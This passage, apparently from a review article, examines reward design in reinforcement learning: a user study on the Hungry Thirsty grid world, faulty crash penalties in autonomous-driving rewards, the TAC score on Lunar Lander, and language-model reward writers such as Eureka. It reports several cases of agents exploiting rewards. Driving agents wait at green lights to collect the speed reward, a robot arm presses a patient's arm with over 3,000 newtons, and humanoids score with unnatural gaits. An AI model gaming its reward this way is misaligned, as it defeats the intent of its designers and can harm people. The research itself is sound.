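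The test is easy to fail because a difference of 20,000 is only 4 steps per episode, and someone who had rejected three rewards could fail on any of nine comparisons. The test also doesn't account for the algorithm and settings that the participant chose, so it can't show whether the final reward was the best one for that algorithm and those settings. An alternative test in the paper's appendix, which compares averages over the three algorithms, found overfitting in 11 of 24 participants (46%).

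### Why the agent keeps drinking

One participant submitted [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0], explaining that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and better to be only hungry than only thirsty. This ranking is sensible, since a thirsty agent can't eat. But Booth and colleagues report that the optimal policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever.

To see why, suppose food and water are nine steps apart, as in the hardest layout of the 4×4 grid, and an agent that keeps drinking never gets thirsty. It earns 0.3 per step at the water and the same on the way to the food as long as it isn't thirsty, so it loses no reward by walking there. It can then eat for ten steps on average, earning 1.0 on each of the first nine and −0.35 on the last, when it gets thirsty. The total is 8.65, compared with 3 for ten steps of drinking, so the agent gains 5.65 by eating.

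The agent then has to walk back thirsty and hungry for nine steps, earning −1 instead of 0.3 on each. This reduces its total reward by 9 × 1.3 = 11.7, about twice what it gained by eating. The chance of reaching the food before getting thirsty is also only 0.9⁹, or 39%, and otherwise the agent has to turn back without eating.

The same calculation works for other rewards:

| Reward | Gain from a meal | Cost of walking back 3 steps | Cost of walking back 9 steps |
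|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0, 1, 1] | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0] | 5.65 | 3.9 | 11.7 |
| [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0] | 4.5 | 1.65 | 4.95 |

Another participant submitted the reward in the last row. It makes the trip worthwhile when the food is three steps away but not when it is nine steps away, which matches what Booth and colleagues found in their check. With the reward in the middle row, even a three-step trip is barely worthwhile, because the trips that thirst cuts short cancel most of the gain.

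The mistake in the middle reward is in the differences between its four numbers, not in the positive number for being hungry but not thirsty. Subtracting 0.3 from all four gives [−1.3, 0, −0.65, 0.7], which makes that number zero but leaves the optimal policy unchanged because every episode lasts 200 steps. Avoiding thirst is still worth 1.3 per step to a hungry agent, while satisfying hunger is worth only 0.7 to an agent that isn't thirsty. A ranking of the four states doesn't specify the size of these differences or how many steps the agent will spend in each state.

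Of the 30 participants, 83% judged how good each state was in this way, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up or that it matters how often the agent visits a state. One participant remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", since the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food, but still submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0].

Booth and colleagues point out that an earlier study had found the same short-sighted approach in non-experts who trained agents by giving them feedback. *Expectation Alignment*, a 2024 paper, offers a general explanation in which a reward depends on its author's beliefs about how the agent will act when maximizing it. On this account, the drinking agent would result from a wrong belief about its behaviour, even though the reward's author understood the goal. Language models make a similar mistake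 when they write rewards. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes "reward flooding", in which small rewards at every step, such as 0.02 for each move forward, add up until they mask the reward for finishing the task.

### How far the findings extend

The 53% figure does not estimate how often professional designers fail, because most participants were students, they had one hour, and many of the faults showed up only in layouts they may not have seen. In practice, a designer can spend weeks watching agents and revising the reward. But the task was unusually easy to specify, since participants chose only four numbers and could watch an exact measure of the goal during training. Nobody had such a measure in the cancer simulation. Booth and colleagues stress that they studied a single task and that their method requires a known metric.

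The closest follow-up used the same grid world but asked people to choose between rewards instead of writing them. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, showed 11 practitioners 12 trajectories ranked by the task metric, along with pairs of rewards, most of them based on those from the earlier study. The practitioners picked the reward in each pair that they thought best matched the ranking. Without help, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than guessing. The pairs were deliberately tricky, since some rewards ranked states by how good they seemed at the moment. Providing a score for how well a reward agreed with the ranking raised the success rate to 93%. The section on Lunar Lander and Eureka discusses this score further.

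To find out which rewards were better, Muslimani and colleagues trained agents with three algorithms related to Q-learning and many combinations of learning rate and exploration. Their results support the finding that a reward's success depends on the settings. With the better reward in each pair, agents averaged between 30 and 52 steps without hunger per episode, compared with about 96 for the optimal policy. Standard deviations were 34 to 44 steps, so the same reward produced some good agents and some that hardly ate at all.

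Their data also show two faults that are easy to confuse. A reward can make the wrong policy optimal, or it can make the right policy optimal and still lead agents to learn the wrong one. Every reward with a positive number for being hungry but not thirsty led to fewer than 2 steps without hunger on average. Changing [−5, 0, 3.25, 5] to [−5, 1.5, 3.25, 5] reduced the average from 31.6 to 1.2. One of the failures, [−0.05, 0.2, 1, 1], should have worked according to the calculation above. With food nine steps away, a meal gains 8 and the walk back loses 2.25, and the trip still yields a net gain on average when trips cut short by thirst are included. The agents probably found the steady reward at the water first and never explored enough to find something better.

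There is some evidence of the same sensitivity in a more complex task. In *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025), participants had a short time to write rewards for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. They could train a policy, watch videos of the result and revise the reward, as designers normally do. Agents trained with PPO did worse with three of the twelve rewards. These three had terms similar to those in the carefully engineered standard reward, but weighted them differently.

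## Driving: weighing crashes against progress

The thirty practitioners could check their rewards against an exact measure of success, but nobody has such a measure for driving. A good trip is quick, safe, legal and comfortable, and people disagree about how much of one to give up for another. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021; journal version 2023) examined how researchers had turned these aims into numbers and proposed eight checks for reward functions. Under all nine rewards that they could test for risk, driving was still worthwhile at crash rates far above those of drunk teenagers.

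### What the rewards contained

Knox and colleagues collected every paper on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving that they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues, and added some from respected automated driving venues, for a total of 19. They picked ten arbitrarily for close study and wrote to the authors for missing details.

Most of the ten rewards are sums of several terms. They typically add reward for progress or speed and subtract it for collisions, leaving the lane or jerky driving. For example, the reward in the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, adds 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of added speed. It subtracts up to 2 each for overlapping the sidewalk and the opposite lane, and up to 0.00002 for collision damage. On the scale that Knox and colleagues report, wrecking the car completely reduces the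 reward by as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress.

### A crash or a parked car

People who can't agree on weights may still agree on some comparisons. Knox and colleagues used three trajectories: a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway, a car that stays parked, and a drive that reaches its destination. They assumed everyone would rank the successful drive first and the crash last.

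Nine of the ten papers gave enough information to estimate the three returns, and seven of those nine rewards gave the crash a higher return than the parked car. (One of the seven was for a racing game, where this matters less.) Four of the nine show the pattern:

| Task and year of the paper | Crash halfway | Parked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving in CARLA, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout, 2019 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
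| Highway, 2019 | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Intersection, 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The roundabout reward subtracts 10 for a crash but adds 5 for every tenth of a second of driving at 5 metres per second, so 0.2 seconds of driving at that speed cancels out the crash penalty. Because the penalty looks large next to the other terms, the designer would have noticed this only by adding up the rewards over a whole trip.

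### The indifference point

The intersection reward passes this test, but it may still allow too much risk. To find out how much, Knox and colleagues looked for the indifference point, their term for the crash probability at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. The continuity axiom from the section on chemotherapy guarantees that this point exists if the parked car ranks between the other two outcomes.

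The reward comes from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues about crossing intersections. It subtracts 0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds, subtracts 10 for a collision and adds 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed a crossing of about 20 metres that takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps. The returns are then

Success: −0.01 × 20 + 1 = 0.8

Crash halfway: −0.01 × 10 − 10 = −10.1

Parked until the 20-second time limit: −0.01 × 100 = −1.

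If q is the probability of a crash, driving and parking are equally good when

0.8(1 − q) − 10.1q = −1,

which gives q = 1.8/10.9, or 16.5%. An agent that maximizes this reward would rather drive than wait as long as it crashes in fewer than about one in six attempts.

To compare this with human drivers, Knox and colleagues converted it into distance. At the indifference point there are 5.06 successful crossings for every crash, and the crash happens halfway through a crossing. The car therefore covers 5.56 crossings of 0.02 km each, or 0.11 km, per crash. The human rates come from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017), which gives 1,432 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles for American drivers aged 16–17 and 315 for those aged 50–59. For drunk teenagers, Knox and colleagues multiplied the teenage rate by 37.

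| Driver or reward | Kilometres per crash |
|---|---|
| Intersection reward, indifference point | 0.11 |
| Strictest of the nine rewards, indifference point | 1.02 |
| Drunk driver aged 16–17 | about 3,000 |
| Driver aged 16–17 | about 112,000 |
| Driver aged 50–59 | about 511,000 |

American law lets sober teenagers drive but not drunk ones, so these rates give a rough idea of what society accepts. The strictest reward, from a 2019 paper on driving through crowds, makes driving worthwhile for a car that crashes about 3,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. (The review gives 2,000, which is closer to the ratio if the human distance is in miles.) The comparison is crude, since police never hear of many minor crashes and intersections are more dangerous than an average stretch of road, but neither point comes close to explaining a gap this large.

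The reward also makes a larger crash risk worthwhile at intersections where the car's view is blocked, because Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds there instead of 20. Waiting out the time limit then brings a total penalty of 3 instead of 1, and if the crossing still takes 4 seconds, the acceptable risk rises to 3.8/10.9, or 35%.

The same numbers also govern smaller choices, such as whether to hurry, which arguably come up more often than the choice between driving and staying parked. Crossing one second sooner raises the agent's reward by 0.05, while a crash scores 10.9 below a successful crossing. The agent therefore gains by hurrying if this adds less than 0.46 percentage points to the risk of a crash, or about one extra crash per 220 crossings.

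### The other checks

Failing any of the first four checks in the table means that the reward has a fault. The last four only give warnings.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | 13 of 19 papers shaped the reward, 2 more arguably did |
| Wrong order of crash and parking | 7 of 9 |
| Too much risk at the indifference point | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes that agents learn to use | one mild case |
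| Missing aims | not counted |
| Aims counted twice | not counted |
| Trial-and-error design | 8 of 8 whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description of the task | 9 of 10 |

Knox and colleagues use "shaping" to mean rewarding ways of driving rather than results, such as staying in the middle of the lane, not changing lanes or steering straight. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. None of the eight closely studied papers with shaping separated it from the rest of the reward or discussed whether it was safe in the sense of potential-based shaping, and only two acknowledged using it. One of those two was the racing-game paper with the mild loophole, in which the cars missed the fastest line through bends partly because the reward kept them near the centre of the track. *Misalignment from Treating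 Means as Ends* (2025) gives a theoretical example in which mixing even a little reward for a means into the reward for the end leads to very poor results.

An aim left out of the reward is easy to overlook because the agent gives it no weight. The intersection reward has no term for comfort, so the agent is not penalized for braking hard. The opposite mistake is to count the same thing twice. For example, penalties for collisions and for repair costs both include damage to the car.

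The trial-and-error result matches what Booth and colleagues found in their survey. Knox and colleagues object that trial and error changes the task to suit a particular algorithm. They accept it when designers are tuning a separate shaping reward, and when a trained agent's behaviour reveals something about the task that the designers had not considered.

The last check is whether a paper gives the reward function, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a run. Only one of the ten papers gives all four. Without these details, a reader can't calculate an indifference point, since both the step length and the time limit affect it.

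### Why a larger crash penalty is not enough

To match the crash rate of sober teenagers, the intersection reward would need a crash penalty of about 10 million instead of 10. Driving would then be better than waiting only for an agent that crashes less than once in 5.6 million crossings. An agent that has improved to one crash per 1,000 crossings would average about −10,000 for driving, compared with −1 for waiting. It would do best to stop driving, and would then get no more practice.

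This also happens in experiments. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that agents hardly moved when their rewards contained only penalties, and drove too cautiously under another reward with large safety penalties. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a small bonus for every step without a collision, which a car receives even while parked.

Standing still can also pay when the crash penalty is not the problem. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, compared a popular reward called Roach, which adds up terms for speed, position and direction, with one based on the share of the route completed. They trained agents in CARLA with PPO and varied the mini-batch size, the number of examples that the algorithm uses for each update. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every infraction:

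| Reward | Score with 256 examples per update | Score with 1,024 examples per update |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| Route completion | 21 | 38 |

With the larger batches, the Roach agents got stuck standing still on many routes, where they received good position and direction rewards. By the end of training they had started to accelerate but could not yet steer. Even with smaller batches, some agents learned to wait at green lights. A car standing at a red light gets the full reward for correct speed, so waiting for the next red light was an easy way to collect more reward.

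Designers can also penalize standing still. *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025) subtracts 10 points for a dangerous stop. This discourages the car from blocking the road, but the penalty is the same as for a collision.

Knox and colleagues suggest starting with an agent that already drives fairly well, or raising the crash penalty gradually until it reaches its true value. The gradual increase is temporary shaping, so it does not affect which policy is optimal in the end. *CORAL* (2026) also changes its weights in stages, but its reward for reaching the goal grows with each one. Unless the crash penalty grows at least as fast, the reward justifies a greater risk of crashing in later stages.

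Some algorithms clip rewards to a fixed range to keep learning stable, which can shrink even a very large crash penalty. In his lectures, Knox gives the example of a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for arriving. If rewards are clipped to between −1 and 1, the collision reward becomes −1. Driving then has a higher expected return than staying parked, which returns 0, whenever the risk of a crash is below 50%.

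### What discounting does to the balance

The review's calculations leave out discounting, although almost all the papers used it. With γ = 0.99 and steps of 0.1 seconds, which are common in driving simulators, a reward 22.9 seconds away counts for 10% of its value.

Discounting can reduce the weight of a crash. Suppose a car earns a reward of 1 per step and will crash after 50 seconds, or 500 steps. Without discounting, any crash penalty above 500 makes parking the better choice. At γ = 0.99, the penalty has to exceed about 15,100, because the crash is discounted more heavily than the rewards that come before it.

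When the danger is close and the reward is far off, discounting has the opposite effect. Suppose the car must cross a dangerous junction now to reach a destination 60 seconds away, with 100 points for arriving, −10 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. Without discounting, crossing is worthwhile at any crash risk below 91%. At γ = 0.99, the arrival is worth only 0.24 points, so the limit falls to 2.3%. The effect is smaller in the short intersection task, where applying γ = 0.99 at every step lowers the acceptable risk from 16.5% to 12.9%.

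The same penalty can therefore be too small to deter a distant crash but large enough to keep the car from setting off. For tasks that end, such as a drive, Knox recommends leaving discounting out of the task definition and treating any discount factor the algorithm needs as a separate setting. The learned behaviour still depends on that setting, but a designer can check the behaviour against the undiscounted return.

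### Many aims on one scale

Aims other than avoiding crashes are also hard to measure. If progress is rewarded by the share of the route completed, a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway earns the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second. Breaking the law can lead to fines, lost time and sometimes imprisonment, and there is no obvious way to weigh these against each other.

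They propose expressing everything in money. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, drivers aged 50–59 are involved in 1.25 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Assuming one death per crash, a car with their record would lose about 15 cents per mile to the risk of death, so most trips would still be worthwhile. A car with a fatal crash every 1,000 miles would lose $11,600 per mile and should not be driven. Using money justifies the size of the penalty, but an agent that is still learning would face the same obstacle as before.

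Another approach is to choose the weights after training. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains agents with randomly varied weights and fixes the weights only when it uses the trained agent. Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, also vary the weights, so that each agent meets many different kinds of driver. Their reward adds 0.25 for each waypoint along the route and subtracts C(1 + 0.1v) for hitting another vehicle at v metres per second, where C is a random number between 0 and 1. A crash at 10 metres per second therefore subtracts at most 2 points, which is the reward for eight waypoints. Jaeger and colleagues point out that varying the weights may require more training data, since the agent has to learn many policies, and that someone still has to tune the weights afterwards.

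### Rewards published since the review

Jaeger and colleagues' route-completion reward reflects a clear change in one part of practice. They cite the review and publish the full reward, the conditions that end a run, the discount factor and the step length. They also avoid most shaping, but keep a penalty for straying from the centre of the lane because agents trained without it ignored lane markings.

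Their reward pays 100 points over the whole route, less deductions for faults such as speeding. A collision ends the run and costs 1 point more. With no other faults, the returns are

Success: 100

Crash halfway: 50 − 1 = 49

Parked: 0.

Jaeger and colleagues' reward gives the drive that ends in a crash a higher return than staying parked, as do seven of the nine older rewards, so no crash risk is high enough to give parking the higher expected return. On a 1 km training route, any drive that gets further than 10 metres before crashing has a higher return than not driving. Jaeger and colleagues kept the crash penalty small so that agents would not learn to avoid driving early in training.

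The main deterrent to crashing is the loss of reward for the rest of the route. Halfway along, that reward is 50 points without discounting. But the agents learn with γ = 0.99 and ten steps per second, so at their average speed of 16.4 km/h, the remaining progress on a 1 km route is worth at most about 4.6 points. Nevertheless, the final agent had far fewer collisions than one trained with Roach, and its driving score was 64 instead of 22. Part of this improvement came from using 30 times as much training data.

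Two other rewards from 2025 rank the crash below the parked car but still allow a great deal of risk. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, give 1 point for reaching the goal and subtract 0.75 for a collision. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for arriving and subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If a parked car scores 0 and a crash ends the drive, these terms give the following limits:

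| Reward | Highest crash risk at which driving beats parking |
|---|---|
| Cornelisse and colleagues | 57% |
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning*, hitting a vehicle | 71% |
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning*, hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 62.5% |

The table omits the second paper's rewards for speed and progress. In the first paper, the car can continue after a collision, so a drive that reaches the goal with one penalized collision earns 0.25, more than standing still.

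*Beyond Policy Support* (October 2026) scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds and gives any stretch with a collision −5, however much progress the car made in it. Within a stretch, crashing therefore scores lower than standing still, which is an improvement. But if full progress earns 1 per step, a clean stretch can score up to 27.5 points, which more than offsets the −5 for a crash in the next one.

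These few examples are not a systematic sample, but they show that rewards with the faults described in the review still appear. They also show that an indifference point does not predict how often a trained agent will crash. In 10,000 test scenes of up to nine seconds each, Cornelisse and colleagues' agents collided only 0.44% of the time, far below the 57% limit, because they could usually reach the goal without taking risks. That is still at least one collision per 34 minutes of driving, approximately. The reward matters most when driving safely takes longer, and a limit of 57% then gives the agent little reason to wait.

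## Lunar Lander and Eureka: tools that help set rewards, or write them

Knox and colleagues found the faults in the driving rewards by comparing the returns of a crash, a parked car and a successful trip. Designers can make the same kind of comparison while choosing the numbers, before they train anything, and two recent tools help them do it. Other tools have a language model write drafts of the whole reward, then train agents to find out which draft works.

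### Scoring a reward against a person's ranking

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) measures how far a reward function and a person agree about which trajectories are better. Muslimani and colleagues introduced it in the 2025 study in which practitioners chose between rewards for the Hungry Thirsty task. The person compares pairs of trajectories, and the designer calculates the return of each trajectory under the proposed reward and discount factor. TAC is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

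TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that have the same order in the reward's ranking and the person's, and Q is the number that have opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. Like tau, TAC is 1 for full agreement and −1 for a complete reversal.

Suppose a person ranks five flights of a simulated lunar lander, and a designer tries three reward functions without discounting. Reward 1 gives 100 for a safe landing, −100 for a crash and −1 for every step with the engine on. Reward 2 lowers the engine penalty to 0.1, and reward 3 gives 100 for a safe landing and nothing else.

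| Flight, best first | Engine steps | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lands on the pad quickly | 80 | 20 | 92 | 100 |
| Lands on the pad slowly | 150 | −50 | 85 | 100 |
| Lands safely beside the pad | 60 | 40 | 94 | 100 |
| Hovers until time runs out | 300 | −300 | −30 | 0 |
| Crashes at once | 10 | −110 | −101 | 0 |
| **TAC** | | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

Reward 1 gets three of the ten pairs wrong, because it ranks the landing beside the pad above both landings on it and the crash above hovering. Reward 2 corrects only the order of the crash and hovering. Reward 3 orders six pairs correctly and leaves four tied, which gives it the highest score, 6/√(10 × 6) = 0.77. But it is sparse, so it would probably be the hardest for an agent to learn from.

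Multiplying the reward by a positive constant does not change the TAC score, and neither does potential-based shaping in an endless task, as long as both trajectories in each pair start from the same state. Unlike some earlier measures, TAC doesn't require a correct reward to compare with.

The TAC score depends on which trajectories the person compares. Muslimani and colleagues give a driving example in which a successful trip returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. This reward puts the three outcomes in the right order, so its TAC is 1. They then add a drive with a 10% chance of crashing. Its expected return is 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rank it below. One of the six pairs is now wrong, and TAC falls to 0.67. Without the risky drive, a designer would have missed this fault, which is the kind that the indifference point reveals.

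Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing trajectories that differ clearly in behaviour, for example by taking them from agents partly trained on different rewards. In the Hungry Thirsty task, scores based on 12 such trajectories agreed closely with scores based on 1,200.

### Eleven practitioners and eight weights

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested whether TAC helps people who set reward weights themselves. They used Lunar Lander, a standard task in which a craft must land between two flags. Its reward is a weighted sum of eight terms. Four depend on changes in distance to the pad, speed, tilt and leg contact, and the other four depend on side engine use, main engine use, crashing and landing safely.

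One researcher played the domain expert and chose the better flight in each of 148 pairs of video clips. The 11 participants, all practitioners with advanced degrees, saw 15 of these pairs and adjusted the weights until they were satisfied. After each change, everyone saw the new returns of both flights in every pair. Six participants also saw the TAC score. The other five, the control group, could have used the returns to count how often they agreed with the expert's choices.

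Muslimani and colleagues then trained five agents on each final reward and tested them in 125 landings. A landing counted as a success if at least one leg touched down on the pad. The average success rate was 63% with TAC and 20% without it.

| TAC of the final reward | Success rate | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 99.2% | TAC |
| 0.76 | 100% | TAC |
| 0.75 | 60% | TAC |
| 0.73 | 16.8% | TAC |
| 0.68 | 0% | Control |
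| 0.64 | 99.2% | Control |
| 0.62 | 100% | TAC |
| 0.61 | 0% | Control |
| 0.42 | 0% | TAC |
| 0.41 | 0% | Control |
| 0.24 | 0% | Control |

The difference between the groups is statistically significant in the paper's one-sided test (p = 0.042). A two-sided test would give about 0.08, and the study had only 11 people, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

A low score was a reliable warning. All three rewards that scored below 0.5 failed because of their weights. Two had the wrong sign on the distance term, so they rewarded the lander for moving away from the pad, and the third gave 20 points for a crash.

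Scores between 0.6 and 0.75 were a poor guide to what an agent would learn. The reward with a TAC of 0.73 gave 1,000 for a safe landing and 0 for everything else, like reward 3 above, and agents trained with it rarely learned to reach the pad. The rewards that scored 0.68 and 0.62 had the same weights for distance, leg contact, crashing and landing, but agents never landed successfully with the first and always did with the second. The first also subtracted 0.1 per step for each engine in use and penalized tilt ten times as heavily as the second did. If a careful landing needed both engines for 100 steps, the engine penalty would total 20 points, as much as the difference between the first reward's values for landing and crashing. This may explain why agents failed with it, although the study did not test that.

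Participants with TAC reported a lower workload on a standard questionnaire, averaging 2.81 compared with 4.07 in the control group. They still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without TAC. Muslimani and colleagues therefore also fit the eight weights automatically to the expert's 148 judgements, using a smooth approximation of TAC. Agents trained on the fitted rewards succeeded 70% of the time, about as often as agents trained on rewards from participants with TAC. Agents trained on the reward that comes with Lunar Lander always succeeded.

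### From objectives to weights

TAC can show that a reward is wrong, but the designer still has to choose the terms and guess the next weights. Shi and Knox propose a three-step procedure for both tasks.

1. The designer lists the objectives and keeps asking why each one matters. For a car trip, avoiding traffic and avoiding roadworks both come down to saving time. The designer then finds something measurable for each underlying objective, such as the trip's duration in seconds.
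2. An algorithm shortens the list, using a diagram of which variables cause which others. It treats a variable as covered if the variable is on the list or if all its direct causes are covered, and it finds the cheapest list that covers everything the designer needs.
3. A person answers questions about pairs of hypothetical trajectories, and the answers determine the weights.

The second step avoids counting the same aim twice, one of the faults in the review of driving rewards, but it can also discard something useful. For example, if distance and average speed determine a trip's duration and are easier to measure, the algorithm may keep only those two. But duration is distance divided by speed, which no weighted sum of the two can reproduce, so the reward might be unable to express a simple wish to arrive early unless the designer adds the ratio as a separate term.

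The third step is easiest to see with two terms. The route planner in the first section subtracts 1 per minute and some weight w per dollar. Suppose the designer knows only that w is between 0 and 5. Someone who would pay $4 to save 10 minutes must have a w below 2.5, so one answer halves the range. Ten answers that each halve the range narrow it to a width of about 0.005.

With more terms, each answer cuts away part of a many-sided region of possible weights. The algorithm creates the next pair of trajectories so that the cut passes through the middle of what remains. The number of questions grows at most in proportion to n log κ, where n is the number of terms, κ = nR/ε, R is the size of the initial range and ε is the error the designer will accept. For eight terms, a range of 1 and an error of 0.01, κ is 800 and n log₂ κ is about 77. For an error of 0.001, n log₂ κ is about 104. The bound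 leaves out a constant factor, so these are not actual numbers of questions, but they show that ten times the precision takes only about a third more questions.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The person's preferences must follow a weighted sum of the chosen terms, every answer must be consistent with that sum, and the algorithm must be free to invent trajectories with any combination of outcomes, including some that may be physically impossible.

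A single mistake can make the final estimate wrong. If someone whose true w is 2 wrongly refuses to pay the $4, the range becomes 2.5 to 5. Correct answers from then on lead the algorithm to 2.5, and because it never repeats a question, the error never shows up as a contradiction. Mistakes also become more likely as the range narrows, since the two options in each question become almost equally good. Shi and Knox prove their results mathematically and report no experiments, so it remains unclear how well people can answer such questions.

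### How Eureka writes a reward

Neither tool tests whether an agent can learn from the reward. Eureka does, by training an agent on every draft. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to write rewards for simulated robots. One round has four steps:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that shows which variables it can use. It writes 16 reward functions as short programs.
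2. PPO trains an agent with each program that runs without errors.
3. A task metric, which Ma and colleagues call the fitness function, scores the agents.
4. GPT-4 receives the best reward and a summary of how its separate terms and the task metric changed during training. It then writes 16 new versions.

The instructions to GPT-4 resemble advice to a human designer. If a reward term hardly changes during training, the agent is failing to improve it, so GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or remove the term. If one term is much larger than the others, GPT-4 should rescale it to a suitable range.

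For each task, Ma and colleagues ran five searches of five rounds each, which produced up to 400 rewards. Each search took less than a day on eight A100 graphics processors.

Eureka's rewards did at least as well as rewards written by researchers on 24 of 29 tasks (83%), and the average improvement was 52% on a normalized scale. When GPT-4 received only the task metric and not the separate reward terms, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%. In another experiment, a simulated hand first learned to turn a pen to random positions, then learned to spin it for many cycles.

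Because the rewards are programs, a person can read them and find mistakes. In one example from the paper, GPT-4 improved a reward for turning an object in a robot hand by changing a constant from 20 to 30, rewriting the distance term and adding a penalty for turning too fast. The penalty applies above a speed of 0.5 and equals 0.2 × exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)). It is about 0.2 just above the threshold but only about 0.016 at a speed of 1, so the agent loses less by turning much too fast than slightly too fast.

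### How such methods compare in 2026

Many variants followed, but their developers tested them on different tasks with different language models. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) compared six published methods, including Eureka, on 21 simulated robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing all the rewards. Five of the methods trained 40 agents per search, in five rounds of eight, while the sixth, CARD, trained four.

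REvolve was the strongest published method overall. It keeps separate populations of rewards and combines successful ones, whereas Eureka builds only on the best one. No other method was consistently better than the rest, so three years of refinements had brought little measurable progress over Eureka under equal conditions.

The study also tested 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped:

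- keeping the version of the agent from the point in training where it earned the most under its own reward
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- using success at the task to score the rewards
- showing the language model the last four turns of the search

More rounds of revision did not always help either. Ma and colleagues had called Eureka's repeated rounds indispensable. But in the 2026 study, when Eureka could try 16 rewards in total, writing them all at once worked about as well as writing them over several rounds on seven of ten robot-arm tasks. On the other three, a single round did worst. The two findings come from different tasks and language models, and a stronger model may need less revision. Another reason, the study suggests, is that later rounds mostly adjust the weights of existing terms.

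Its own method, ERA, combines a few simple choices, most of them from earlier work. One version selects rewards using the benchmark's own measure and came first in the overall ranking. The other uses a vision-language model to look at images of the agent and rate how well it did the task, and came second, about level with REvolve. Both kept their places when the ranking left out the tasks used to develop them.

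### What a person still has to supply

All these tools need some standard of good behaviour. Shi and Knox's procedure and TAC get it from a person's judgements, and Eureka gets it from a task metric. Eureka's search will not correct an incomplete metric. When Ma and colleagues used forward speed as the metric for a running humanoid, Eureka found a fast but awkward gait. They then replaced the automatic feedback with comments from a person, and most of the 20 viewers preferred the new gait, although it was somewhat slower.

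*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports worse cases. A simulated robot arm scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Nine humanoid agents earned over 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, but human raters judged all nine movements unnatural. To check that the benchmark was at fault, the researchers wrote simple programs that earned similar rewards by hopping backwards or rocking in place. Only two people, both researchers on the study, rated the agents' movements, but other raters would be unlikely to disagree.

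A vision-language model can replace the metric, but its ratings cover only what is visible, so it may miss the force on the patient's arm, for example. Its ratings were also least accurate for the best agents, which makes selection less reliable as the agents improve. For high-scoring agents, its ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for human raters. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) instead has the language model derive the metrics from a description of the task. It reports that the average reward function produced this way fails, so the search has to run several times to find a good one.

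The automated methods also need a lot of computing. In the 2026 comparison, a search for one humanoid task took about 24 hours on an H200, a powerful graphics chip. Calculating TAC requires no training, so Muslimani and colleagues could update it after every change. They left language-model tools out of their study because participants would have had to wait too long for each result.

Sarukkai, Shacklett and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions*, had a language model write only a function that roughly estimates progress on the task. The agent earns extra reward for reaching levels of progress it has rarely visited. On a set of tasks for two robot hands, this method needed to try only a twentieth as many reward functions as the best earlier method.

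Finally, someone has to decide which variables a reward can use. The Lunar Lander participants received eight fixed terms, and Shi and Knox's procedure needs a measurable variable for every objective. Eureka chooses its own terms, but its instructions forbid any variable that the simulator doesn't provide. If the simulator doesn't provide the force on a patient's arm, Eureka can't write a reward that limits it.

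When Ma and colleagues started Eureka from human-written rewards, it improved on every one they tried, including poor ones, and did better than it did without them. They suggest that designers generally know which variables matter but are less skilled at combining them into a reward.

### Can an automated search overfit?

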